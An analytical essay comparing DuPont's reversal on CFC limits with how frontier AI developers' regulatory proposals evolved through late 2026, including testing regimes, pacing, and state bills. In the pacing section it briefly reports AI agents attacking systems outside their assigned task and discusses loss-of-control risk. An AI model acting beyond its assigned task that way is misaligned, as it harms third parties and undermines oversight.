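# What DuPont's Reversal on CFCs Predicts About Frontier AI Firms and Regulation

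## How DuPont moved from opposing CFC limits to supporting them

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that for decades cooled refrigerators and air conditioners, propelled aerosol sprays and cleaned electronic parts. They also destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that shields life on Earth from the sun's ultraviolet light. DuPont, an American chemical company and the largest producer of CFCs, resisted limits on them for more than a decade after scientists warned of this damage in 1974. It came to support an international limit in 1986, and in 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs.

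Historians disagree about why DuPont came to support limits on CFCs. Like DuPont, frontier AI developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) sell a product that many researchers consider dangerous, and they have opposed some limits while asking governments for others. An explanation that fits DuPont should yield a prediction about when these companies will accept binding rules.

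### The product and its largest maker

Chemists at General Motors identified CFCs as refrigerants in 1928, and its partner DuPont helped perfect the manufacturing process. CFCs were cheap and, unlike earlier refrigerants, neither toxic nor flammable. DuPont and other manufacturers spent the next four decades promoting further uses, including aerosol propellants, solvents and the gases that expand insulating foam (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018, *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*). By 1974, hairsprays, deodorants and similar aerosols accounted for about half of the world's emissions of ozone-depleting substances, weighted by the damage each substance does.

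CFCs react with almost nothing near the ground, so they were safe to use indoors, but they also last long enough to reach the stratosphere, roughly 9 to 30 miles up. There sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. Chlorine converts ozone into ordinary oxygen without being used up, so a single atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the surface, where it causes skin cancer and damages crops.

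DuPont held more than half of US CFC production capacity in the mid-1970s and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a history written with help from DuPont officials. CFCs were a growing commodity business in which DuPont's scale gave it an advantage over smaller rivals. They were expensive to ship relative to their price, so producers built plants near large markets. DuPont's main foreign competitors, such as ICI in Britain and Atochem in France, therefore worked largely under other governments' rules.

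### 1974 to 1985: resistance, a lost fight over aerosols, and a lull

In 1974 Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a paper in *Nature* arguing that CFCs would rise to the stratosphere and deplete ozone. They had a theory and laboratory chemistry, but no measurement of ozone loss. DuPont and other producers paid for academic research to test the theory, and DuPont asked Congress and federal agencies to delay regulation for two or three years while the work went on. It promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. It also warned of the economic cost of acting early. A spokesman estimated that industries connected with CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the US economy and employed over 200,000 people.

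Andersen and colleagues, who worked on the later phase-out, recount that CFC manufacturers also bought full-page newspaper advertisements questioning the science, and that the industry worked behind the scenes to blacklist researchers who publicly supported controls. One aerosol trade magazine reportedly suggested that Molina and Rowland were Soviet agents.

DuPont lost the fight over CFC aerosols, and companies began abandoning them before the federal government acted. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large consumer products company, announced that it would drop CFC propellants, and other brands followed. Oregon banned CFC aerosols, and legislators in a dozen states introduced bills to regulate the chemicals. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and two other federal bodies banned CFCs as aerosol propellants in March 1978, according to the EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric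 Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993). Canada and Sweden also acted, but most of Europe did not, so European producers kept a market that American producers had lost.

DuPont supported some regulation in these years. Irving Shapiro, a lawyer who became its chief executive in 1974, thought the chemical industry was harming itself by habitually resisting regulation in public. Under Shapiro, the company helped draft the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, and in 1980 it broke with its own trade association to endorse a version of the Superfund law, which made companies pay to clean up abandoned waste sites. Over the same period it fought specific rules on its own products, so its support for legislation in general was a poor guide to how it would respond to limits on those products.

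In 1980, the EPA proposed extending its controls on CFCs from aerosols to other uses. DuPont joined other major producers and users to found a lobbying group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy. The users broadened the group's influence because thousands of American businesses depended on CFCs. US industry blocked the proposal (Dugoua 2023, *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*). The pressure to regulate then eased for reasons outside the industry's control. The National Academy of Sciences lowered its forecast of eventual ozone loss to between 2% and 4%, from earlier figures several times as high, and the Reagan administration, which took office in 1981, was reluctant to adopt new environmental rules. DuPont stopped its research on substitutes.

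### 1986: DuPont backs an international limit

Two events in 1985 reopened the debate over limiting CFCs. In March governments agreed on the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on ozone research but set no limits on CFCs. In May scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica had been falling steeply every spring since at least 1981. Nobody had predicted such a hole, and researchers argued for the next two years over whether CFCs or natural causes were responsible. The discovery had political effects before they settled that question. By 1986 EPA officials were saying publicly that only an immediate 85% cut in CFC production would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere.

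In June 1986, two DuPont employees reassessed the problem. Joe Steed was environmental manager of the division that made Freon, the company's brand of CFCs, and Mac McFarland was an atmospheric scientist. Production figures showed that growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foams had more than made up for the fall in aerosol use, and the company expected that growth to continue indefinitely. Steed and McFarland ran the growing volumes through models like those in a recent World Meteorological Organization report and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. The internal assessment concluded that production should stay at its existing level, and senior management agreed. By Maxwell and Briscoe's account, Steed and the Alliance's director, Kevin Fay, also believed that strict domestic regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted decisively.

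After the Alliance announced its change of position in September 1986, DuPont published its own in a statement sent with a letter dated 26 September. The statement is more cautious than its later reputation suggests. It maintained that current emissions posed "no immediate hazard" and that the scientific uncertainties could take decades to resolve. But all the models now predicted significant ozone loss if emissions grew to three to five times their current level, and scientists could not yet determine a safe rate of growth. DuPont concluded that it would be "prudent to limit worldwide emissions" in the meantime, through a protocol to the Vienna Convention. It also wanted any further US regulation to be consistent with international agreements. The company did not specify a limit or a date, or offer to give up CFCs, though it thought substitutes could reach the market in about five years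 with the right incentives.

Even so, the announcement changed the negotiations. Falkner, in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, writes that DuPont alone destroyed the industry's united opposition to international restrictions. European producers suspected that the Americans had made a technical breakthrough in substitutes. They reluctantly accepted a global limit, but only one loose enough to let output keep growing, and Atochem opposed the treaty until the talks ended.

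The industry's admission that substitutes were about five years away also strengthened the case for going far beyond a cap. The EPA and environmental groups pressed for a complete phase-out within ten years. DuPont preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years, which would have kept CFCs in production until at least 2006.

### 1987: the Montreal Protocol

On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer. Industrialized countries agreed to freeze CFC production and consumption at 1986 levels by 1989, then cut them in two steps to half those levels by 1998. Developing countries with low CFC use could delay compliance by ten years. The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it, which made it harder for producers to escape the limits by moving abroad. It also provided for regular scientific reviews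 so that governments could tighten the schedule as evidence came in.

Critics thought the schedule was weak. The United States had asked for a 95% reduction by the end of the century. David Doniger of the environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council calculated that the exemptions, including one for extra production to supply developing countries, reduced the actual cut to about 35%. Rowland warned that depletion would keep worsening for 20 years even if all releases stopped immediately.

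DuPont, by contrast, objected that the treaty went too far. In the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*, a company spokeswoman said the cutbacks were unnecessary because there was "no imminent hazard to humans or the environment." So a year after it began supporting limits, DuPont still held that the science justified capping CFCs but not reducing them. Maxwell and Briscoe report that the company supported the treaty anyway, because it preferred a diluted compromise to a faster phase-out under US law, and only after American officials had assured it that European producers would gain no competitive advantage.

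### 1988: DuPont decides to end its own production

DuPont made its second decision quickly, straight after refusing to stop making CFCs. Three US senators had asked it to stop in February 1988, according to the New Jersey Institute of Technology's chronology *Additional Dates of Interest*. Richard Heckert, the company's chairman, turned them down on 4 March. In his letter, quoted in Greenpeace's hostile case study *Du Pont*, he maintained that DuPont stood by its 1975 promise to stop if CFCs proved a threat to health. On 14 March the Senate approved the Montreal Protocol by 83 votes to 0.

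The next day the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists led by NASA, published its findings. The Los Angeles Times' *Depletion Greater Than Thought* reported that the ozone layer had thinned by an average of about 2.3% since 1969 over most of the United States, at least twice the loss scientists had predicted, and that the panel left little doubt that CFCs were the cause. McFarland had been the panel's only member from industry. He and Steed now recommended that DuPont curtail production, and on 24 March, nine days after the panel's report, the company announced that it would phase out CFCs entirely. It acted alone rather than wait for the Alliance, and the decision alarmed customers who had billions of dollars' worth of equipment that ran on the chemicals.

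DuPont's promise to end CFC production had no timetable at first, as the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat* noted the following month, and it depended on the arrival of substitutes. In *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, Joseph Glas, who ran the Freon division, later committed the company to a total phase-out of fully halogenated CFCs, which contain no hydrogen, "by the turn of the century." The pledge did not cover related compounds that contain hydrogen, such as HCFC-22, which do less damage to ozone and which DuPont planned to keep selling as replacements.

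Accounts of DuPont's reversal often treat the events of 1986 and 1988 as a single change of position, with some justification. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the March 1988 announcement only sped up a move away from CFCs that managers had begun in 1986, because customers would not stay loyal to a product whose supply governments had capped. An ICI spokesman also saw no major shift in the announcement. A Harvard Business School case study, however, treats March 1988 as the critical turning point.

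DuPont's decisions in 1986 and 1988 may need different explanations, because the company committed itself to quite different things. In 1986, when its managers may well have already foreseen the end of CFCs, DuPont asked governments to limit all producers, at a level that would have left its own current sales intact. In 1988 it committed to giving up CFCs before any law required it to, a step it had refused to take as late as 4 March. DuPont also called the science unresolved when it made the first decision, whereas it made the second within days of a report that largely settled the science.

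### 1990: the London amendments

Governments met in London in June 1990 and extended the 50% cut to a complete phase-out of CFCs by 2000. The revised treaty text, which the Marine Mammal Commission reprints, also moved the deadline for the 50% cut up to 1995. Developing countries, whose use of CFCs was growing fast, had objected that they were paying for a problem rich countries had made. They won a fund to help with the costs and a promise of easier access to substitute technology, but not compulsory licensing, so DuPont and the other large producers kept control of their processes.

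DuPont kept shortening its timetable. In October 1991, after new findings that ozone was disappearing faster than expected, it moved its deadline for ending CFC production to 1996, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991). By then its executives were urging the EPA to hurry, and in 1992 President George H. W. Bush brought the American phase-out forward to the end of 1995. DuPont had earlier wanted 20 to 30 years, but it now planned to finish within ten years of its first statement in favor of a limit.

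### Three explanations and what they predict

Accounts of DuPont's reversal differ on whether the main cause was commercial advantage, the threat of stricter domestic rules, or firmer evidence of harm. If commercial advantage was decisive, firms under similar pressure can be expected to back limits once they have a safer product, or another lead over rivals, that the limits would make more valuable. If the threat of stricter domestic rules was decisive, firms should ask for a single national or international standard when harsher or uneven laws are imminent, and lose interest when that threat passes. If evidence was decisive, firms should resist limits while the harm is in dispute and accept them soon after it is settled, even when doing so costs them money.

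## What frontier AI firms have publicly asked governments to do since 2023

OpenAI and Anthropic have changed direction on regulation twice since 2023, whereas DuPont did so once, when it went from opposing limits on CFCs to asking for them. In 2023 the two AI firms asked for licenses or compulsory safety tests. By 2025 OpenAI was warning against government approval of models, and Anthropic was asking mainly for disclosure. In 2026 both made more detailed and more demanding proposals, and on 30 November each published a call for limits on how fast or how far AI capabilities should grow.

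Other firms changed their positions less. Microsoft asked for licensing in 2023 and has not replaced that proposal, Google has favored lighter oversight throughout, and Meta rejects government review before release. Any explanation based on DuPont's reversal therefore has to account for a retreat from regulation as well as a turn toward it, and for rivals that did not change their positions together.

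### 2023: licenses, audits and an international agency

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in May 2023. He recommended a new federal agency that would license the development of models above a certain level of capability and could revoke the license of a company that broke safety standards. He also wanted independent auditors to check compliance.

In *Governance of superintelligence*, published the same month, Altman, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and its then chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, proposed an international agency for AI systems far more capable than people. Their model was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. They did not want to stop superintelligence. It was getting cheaper to build every year and more groups were trying, so they thought preventing it would take "something like a global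 surveillance regime" and might still fail. They also wanted strict rules to apply only to the most powerful systems, and warned against applying similar standards to technology "far below this bar," in a passage reprinted in The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*.

Microsoft went into more detail about licensing. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the stated positions of five developers and traces Microsoft's to a 2023 blueprint. Under that plan, a new regulator would license advanced models for deployment and, separately, the data centers where companies train them. Developers would notify the government before large training runs. Operators of critical infrastructure would have "safety brakes" to disconnect a misbehaving system. The plan would have given the government some control before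 a model existed, because it covered data centers and training runs.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, testified to the Senate in July 2023 that new models should have to pass a battery of safety tests, including tests by outside experts, before public release. He compared powerful models to cars and airplanes, which are useful but can kill people if they are designed badly.

*Lab Statements on AI Governance*, by Wei, Moulange and colleagues, catalogues what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had supported in this period. All three backed independent evaluation of models before release. Only OpenAI and Anthropic backed some form of licensing or registration, and Anthropic's version was a registry in which developers would enter large training runs in advance. Google's proposals relied on existing regulators, with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as a central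 source of expertise. Only OpenAI supported a limit on the computing power that goes into new models, an idea similar to the pacing proposals of 2026. The catalogue took nine hours of work, so where it lists no support from a firm, the compilers may have missed a statement.

These were requests for future laws. At the time, the companies accepted only voluntary measures, such as the safety commitments that seven of them, including Meta and Microsoft, made at the White House in July 2023.

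### 2025: disclosure and a light touch

In May 2025 Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before the release of powerful models would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI. Two years earlier he had proposed an agency that could grant and withdraw licenses. He now asked for a single, light federal framework that would let companies move quickly.

Anthropic's support for regulation weakened less sharply. After the international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, it called on governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and to support the measurement of security risks, including by outside evaluators. In that statement, it did not ask for governments to have the power to keep an unsafe model off the market.

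Amodei later explained this choice in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so early laws could easily have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He argued that companies should therefore disclose their safety procedures, test results and serious incidents, which lawmakers could use as evidence to write better-targeted rules later. The argument is reasonable, but it fits poorly with his testimony of July 2023, in which he had already recommended compulsory tests before release. By 2025 Anthropic was asking for less than he had recommended in that testimony.

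Even OpenAI retreated only partly. In late 2025 it warned that superintelligence could bring "potentially catastrophic" risks and urged global safety standards and testing before deployment, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*. In its first full legislative proposal the following summer, OpenAI supported testing but opposed government approval.

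### Summer and autumn 2026: who tests, who can block, who pays

OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed federal plans eight days apart in June 2026. Both companies wanted outsiders to test the most capable models before release, but they disagreed about what should happen when a model did badly.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would require developers to test their models for four catastrophic risks, publish the results and answer to a government agency with authority to act on them. The risks are biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control over AI systems, and the use of AI to speed up AI development itself. According to Quartz (2026), the requirements would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps) by developers that earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion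 on AI research and development.

Amodei based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. A government agency could do the testing itself or authorize private organizations to do it and inspect them. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the release. Amodei accepted that officials might abuse this power, so he confined it to the four risks and asked for protections against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

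OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* would assign the testing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department that already evaluated some models by agreement with developers. Congress would make CAISI permanent and fund it. Once the office had enough staff and expertise, developers would have to submit the most capable models to it for evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would then have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

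Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary with the same title as the blueprint, argues that these terms make a "mandatory" evaluation closer to advice. A developer that disagreed with CAISI would risk lawsuits and damage to its reputation, but neither would undo a catastrophe after release. The deadline rule also weakens the system, because the requirement would lapse when CAISI had too much work. A draft House bill implied a budget of about $100 million a year, from which CAISI would have to hire experts whom AI companies also want. Khan suggests a time-limited extension when CAISI runs late, instead of automatic permission. She also grants that OpenAI's design avoids putting a single government censor between a company and its public, which is the best argument for it.

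The two firms also disagreed about state law. OpenAI wanted Congress to adopt the common elements of safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, build on them, and then preempt, or override, state rules on the same risks. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, presented this "reverse federalism" as a path to a national standard and eventually to a global framework led by the United States. Khan warns that Congress could cancel working state laws immediately, while CAISI would need years to develop the tests meant to replace them. Anthropic opposed preemption unless the federal law at least met the standards in its own proposal.

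Altman made a separate international proposal in the *Financial Times*. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, a forum led by the United States would certify countries, companies and safety standards. Countries and companies that refused to comply could lose access to frontier models and to markets. The proposal revived OpenAI's 2023 comparison to the IAEA, with enforcement through trade.

Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, wanted a body for AI similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which American brokerage firms fund and federal officials oversee. The AI body's reviews of new models would be voluntary at first and could later become a condition of selling them. Google then published a plan for such a body, called the Federal AI Regulation Organization (FARO). According to Pielemeier and colleagues, industry would fund FARO and the government would supervise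 it. Before releasing a "significantly more capable" model, a developer would certify to FARO that it had met the requirements. Established audit firms would check the developer once a year, at first mainly to see whether it had followed its own stated process. Google described this as certification, in contrast to a general government power to block releases.

Who pays the testers affects how independent they can be. OpenAI's plan combined federal funds for CAISI with annual auditors whom each developer would hire and pay. Khan objects that auditors who depend on a client for work have a reason to go easy on it. She adds that government staff could do the assessments directly, since there are only about five frontier developers. To address the same problem, Anthropic proposed assigning assessors at random so that a company could not choose its own. Google would have industry pay for the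 supervising body as well, which saves public money but makes the body depend on the firms it oversees.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejected the idea that the government should review models before release. In his essay *The Future Is for Everyone*, he argued that the United States could lose its lead if it were delayed by even a month. He proposed that companies give the government partly trained models and lend it technical staff during training. Officials would learn about new models early but would not have a final review before release. Pielemeier and colleagues found no mention of outside audits in Meta's statement and almost nothing on public reporting. But Meta was the only one of the five companies to call explicitly for cooperation with law enforcement on security incidents.

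| Proposal | Who tests, and who funds the work | Could anyone stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2023 | Outside testers, as part of a licensing system | Yes, by refusing a license |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | A federal agency or private testers it authorizes; random assignment of assessors | Yes, for four kinds of catastrophic risk |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | CAISI, with federal money; annual auditors paid by the developer | No |
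| Hassabis, summer 2026 | A standards body funded by industry under federal oversight | Not at first; reviews could become a condition of sale |
| Google's FARO, 2026 | Developers certify their own models; audit firms check yearly; industry funds FARO | Only through certification, with no general power to block |
| Meta, 2026 | The government studies partly trained models, with staff lent by developers | No |

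Altman, Amodei and Hassabis agreed that outsiders should examine the most capable models and that ordinary AI products should be exempt from the new rules. They still disagreed sharply about the power to stop a release, which matters most to a company with a product ready to sell. OpenAI left that power out of its federal blueprint. Axios nonetheless reported that the three had converged on "remarkably similar prescriptions," including bodies able to limit access to dangerous systems.

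### 12 September 2026: agreement on pacing

The June proposals dealt mostly with tests on finished models. In September, Amodei asked for slower progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) defined "pacing" as taking enough time to align each model (make it reliably pursue the goals its developers intend), safeguard it, and let outside evaluators confirm the work. Companies would continue training models. After AI began to speed up its own development and a group of AI agents attacked systems outside their assigned task, Amodei came to think that safety work could no longer keep up.

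His plan had three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each developer would give a team of outside assessors continuing, employee-like access, so that they could inspect the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compared them to bank supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic committed to this step at once and asked governments to require it of other developers.
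2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of cooperation between competitors could be legally difficult, so they would need government support. Anthropic had raised a version of this problem in 2023, when it asked for clarity on antitrust law.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and its allies would seek agreement with authoritarian governments, China above all, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking whether each side complied.

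Amodei argued that the second step could achieve only a limited slowdown alone, because if American companies slowed by more than their lead over Chinese developers, the Chinese projects would overtake them without slowing at all. He hoped for an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability.

His rivals responded the same day, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). About an hour after the essay appeared, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer SpaceXAI, wrote that "Dario is right." Musk had signed a 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause but had stayed out of the industry's later calls for a slowdown. Early in the afternoon, Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier." In the evening, Hassabis called the direction correct and added that the details "need working through."

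The three men endorsed a general direction, but none named a rate of progress he would accept or said that day that his company would admit embedded evaluators. David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that otherwise the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture," meaning rules shaped to serve the firms they govern. The main developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House later in the month, and Altman told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI.

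### 30 November 2026: a legislative outline and a limit without a number

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the September plan into an outline for a federal law with five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing. Lifland (2026) quotes much of the detail in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* and responds on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

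Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test the models, and every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators. The government could block training and internal use as well as commercial release, through a defined administrative process. These powers go well beyond Anthropic's June framework, under which the government could stop only deployment. Stopping only deployment would still let a company do a great deal with a powerful model internally, including using it to build the next one.

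The speed limit addresses that use directly. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the work of building more capable successors. Developers already use AI for small parts of the job, such as writing code to filter training data. In the extreme case, a model might design its successor, which would design another, with no human involved or able to follow what was happening. Amodei wanted to prevent the extreme case without banning ordinary uses, so he proposed that a company wait 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The restriction applies to research, so it would not by itself delay sales to customers. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day version on its own models.

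Lifland and colleagues used a forecasting model to estimate the rule's effect. If it began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement, the rule would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both figures are medians with wide uncertainty. Lifland supports the idea but wants a longer period.

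Amodei and Lifland disagree more sharply about the fifth principle, pacing. Amodei wants the government to block models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. Lifland would rather cap the computing power companies use for AI research, and would prefer to pause that research while the United States seeks a deal with China. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable," because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely.

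Amodei also restated Anthropic's position that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He also wrote that compliance with the law should not shield a company from lawsuits when it fails to take reasonable care. Companies often support regulation in exchange for protection from stricter state laws, lawsuits, or both, so Anthropic gives up a good deal by proposing to keep both.

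On the same day, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They still thought it "imperative to continue building smarter AI," but they wanted limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026) reproduces the memo's two principles, which are that the limits should evolve and that developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each successive capability threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve.

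A threshold needs a measure. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had recommended eight days earlier as a common yardstick for developers; Jakub Pachocki is the company's chief scientist. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. For a passage of N tokens (words or pieces of words), the formula is:

perplexity = exp[ −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it) ]

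Here p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among eight equally likely continuations, so a lower score is better. Pachocki argues that much of a modern model's ability comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, which makes the score a useful guide to general progress. He also published OpenAI's own scores, although they would show competitors where the company stood. The measure has limits as a legal trigger because developers would need to run it on the same text for a fair comparison, and it reflects little of what they add later by training a model to use tools or carry out long tasks.

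Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI's memo has no figure for the first limit, nobody to check compliance and no penalty for a company that ignores the rules. Altman and Brockman wrote only that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. OpenAI had not previously proposed that developers prove their safeguards before making more capable systems, so Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, was too dismissive when he called the memo a fancy way of saying there are no limits. But the company still had not asked for governments to have the power to stop developers, and without that power the limits would depend on each developer's consent.

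The two companies had therefore moved closer on the goal but still differed on enforcement. Amodei wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law" (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI leaders beg*). The same day, Hassabis endorsed a call by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, for a global pact to keep AI under human control. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said that week there was "no path forward without regulation."

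DuPont's 1986 statement, like OpenAI's memo, did not specify how strict the limit should be, and governments settled the CFC limit within a year. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found that the developers' appeals had led to no new laws.

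## How the same firms have acted on specific bills

AI developers' general calls for regulation could be misleading, as DuPont's support for environmental laws was in the 1970s, so their actions on specific legislation are a better guide. Since 2023, they have taken positions on a European law, bills in four American states and proposals in Congress.

Anthropic has supported more of these measures than its rivals. OpenAI has changed its position the most. It opposed California's first major frontier AI bill in 2024, and two years later it endorsed state bills it had previously declined to back.

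| Measure | In favor | Against, or seeking changes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, 2024 | Elon Musk, owner of xAI | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic sought amendments, then leaned in favor | Vetoed |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed; xAI signed one chapter | Meta refused | In use since 2025 |
| California SB 53, 2025 | Anthropic | OpenAI asked for a way around separate state rules | Law |
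| New York RAISE Act, 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic backed the final version | An Anthropic co-founder criticized the earlier version | Law, after the governor weakened it |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Technology trade groups | Law |
| Massachusetts proposal, 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI and Google | Undecided in early December 2026 |
| Four California bills, 2026 | OpenAI, from September | OpenAI had earlier withheld support from some of them | SB 813 and AB 1405 became law |

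### The European Union's AI Act and its Code of Practice

OpenAI tried to limit regulation in Brussels around the time it asked for more in Washington. In 2022 it told European officials that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, according to documents *Time* published a year later. In May 2023, Altman recommended a licensing agency to the Senate. Eight days later he said in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, but he dropped the threat within days.

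The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, and its duties for makers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. All these companies must document their models. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose "systemic risk," and their developers must also test the models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, explains how to meet these duties. Companies must comply with the Act even if they choose not to sign the Code.

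OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, although Google warned that the Code and the EU AI Act could slow the development and use of AI in Europe. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and called other parts harmful to innovation. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond what the Act required.

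Signing added little burden because the duties applied anyway, and it gave companies a simpler way to show compliance. The Commission had told companies that did not sign to expect more requests for information. Meta's refusal is therefore stronger evidence of its views than signing is of its rivals' views.

### California: SB 1047 and SB 53

California's SB 1047 went much further than the disclosure laws that followed it. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in 2024 to cover models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. The state attorney general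 could have sued violators.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote in August 2024 that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and that Congress, not the states, should deal with these risks. His position was compatible with Altman's request for a federal licensing agency fifteen months earlier. But Congress was not close to creating one, so if the bill failed, developers would in practice have only their voluntary commitments.

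Anthropic took a middle position. In July 2024 it asked Wiener to remove a proposed state regulator from the bill, reduce the state's power to enforce safety practices before a disaster, and focus on holding companies responsible for disasters that occurred. Wiener accepted several of the changes. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Musk supported the bill. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost without considering how people would use them.

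Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, dropped the outside audits and the ban on dangerous releases. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks (their plans for finding and reducing catastrophic risks) and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law also protects employees who raise concerns. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before Newsom signed it in September 2025.

OpenAI's position was less clear. In an August 2025 letter to Newsom that did not mention SB 53, Lehane asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state rules if it had signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already done both. It welcomed SB 53 after Newsom signed it, and a year later Lehane listed the law among those OpenAI "has supported." That overstates OpenAI's support, because before the signing it had asked for an alternative to separate state requirements.

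### New York and Illinois: audits removed, then restored

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, complained that it could impose multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical violations and so endanger smaller companies. Alex Bores, the assembly member who co-wrote the bill, replied that it did not apply to small companies.

Governor Kathy Hochul then persuaded lawmakers to weaken the reporting requirements and reduce the penalties, which brought the law closer to California's, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). The legislature's version had also required independent audits. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* attributes the removal of that requirement to months of negotiation under heavy industry influence. OpenAI and Anthropic supported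 the law after Hochul signed it in December.

Illinois revived the audit requirement in SB 315, which became law in July 2026. It requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the bill while it could still have failed. NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, three technology trade groups, opposed it. They argued that the audit requirement was premature because there were no certified auditors, settled methods or accepted safety standards.

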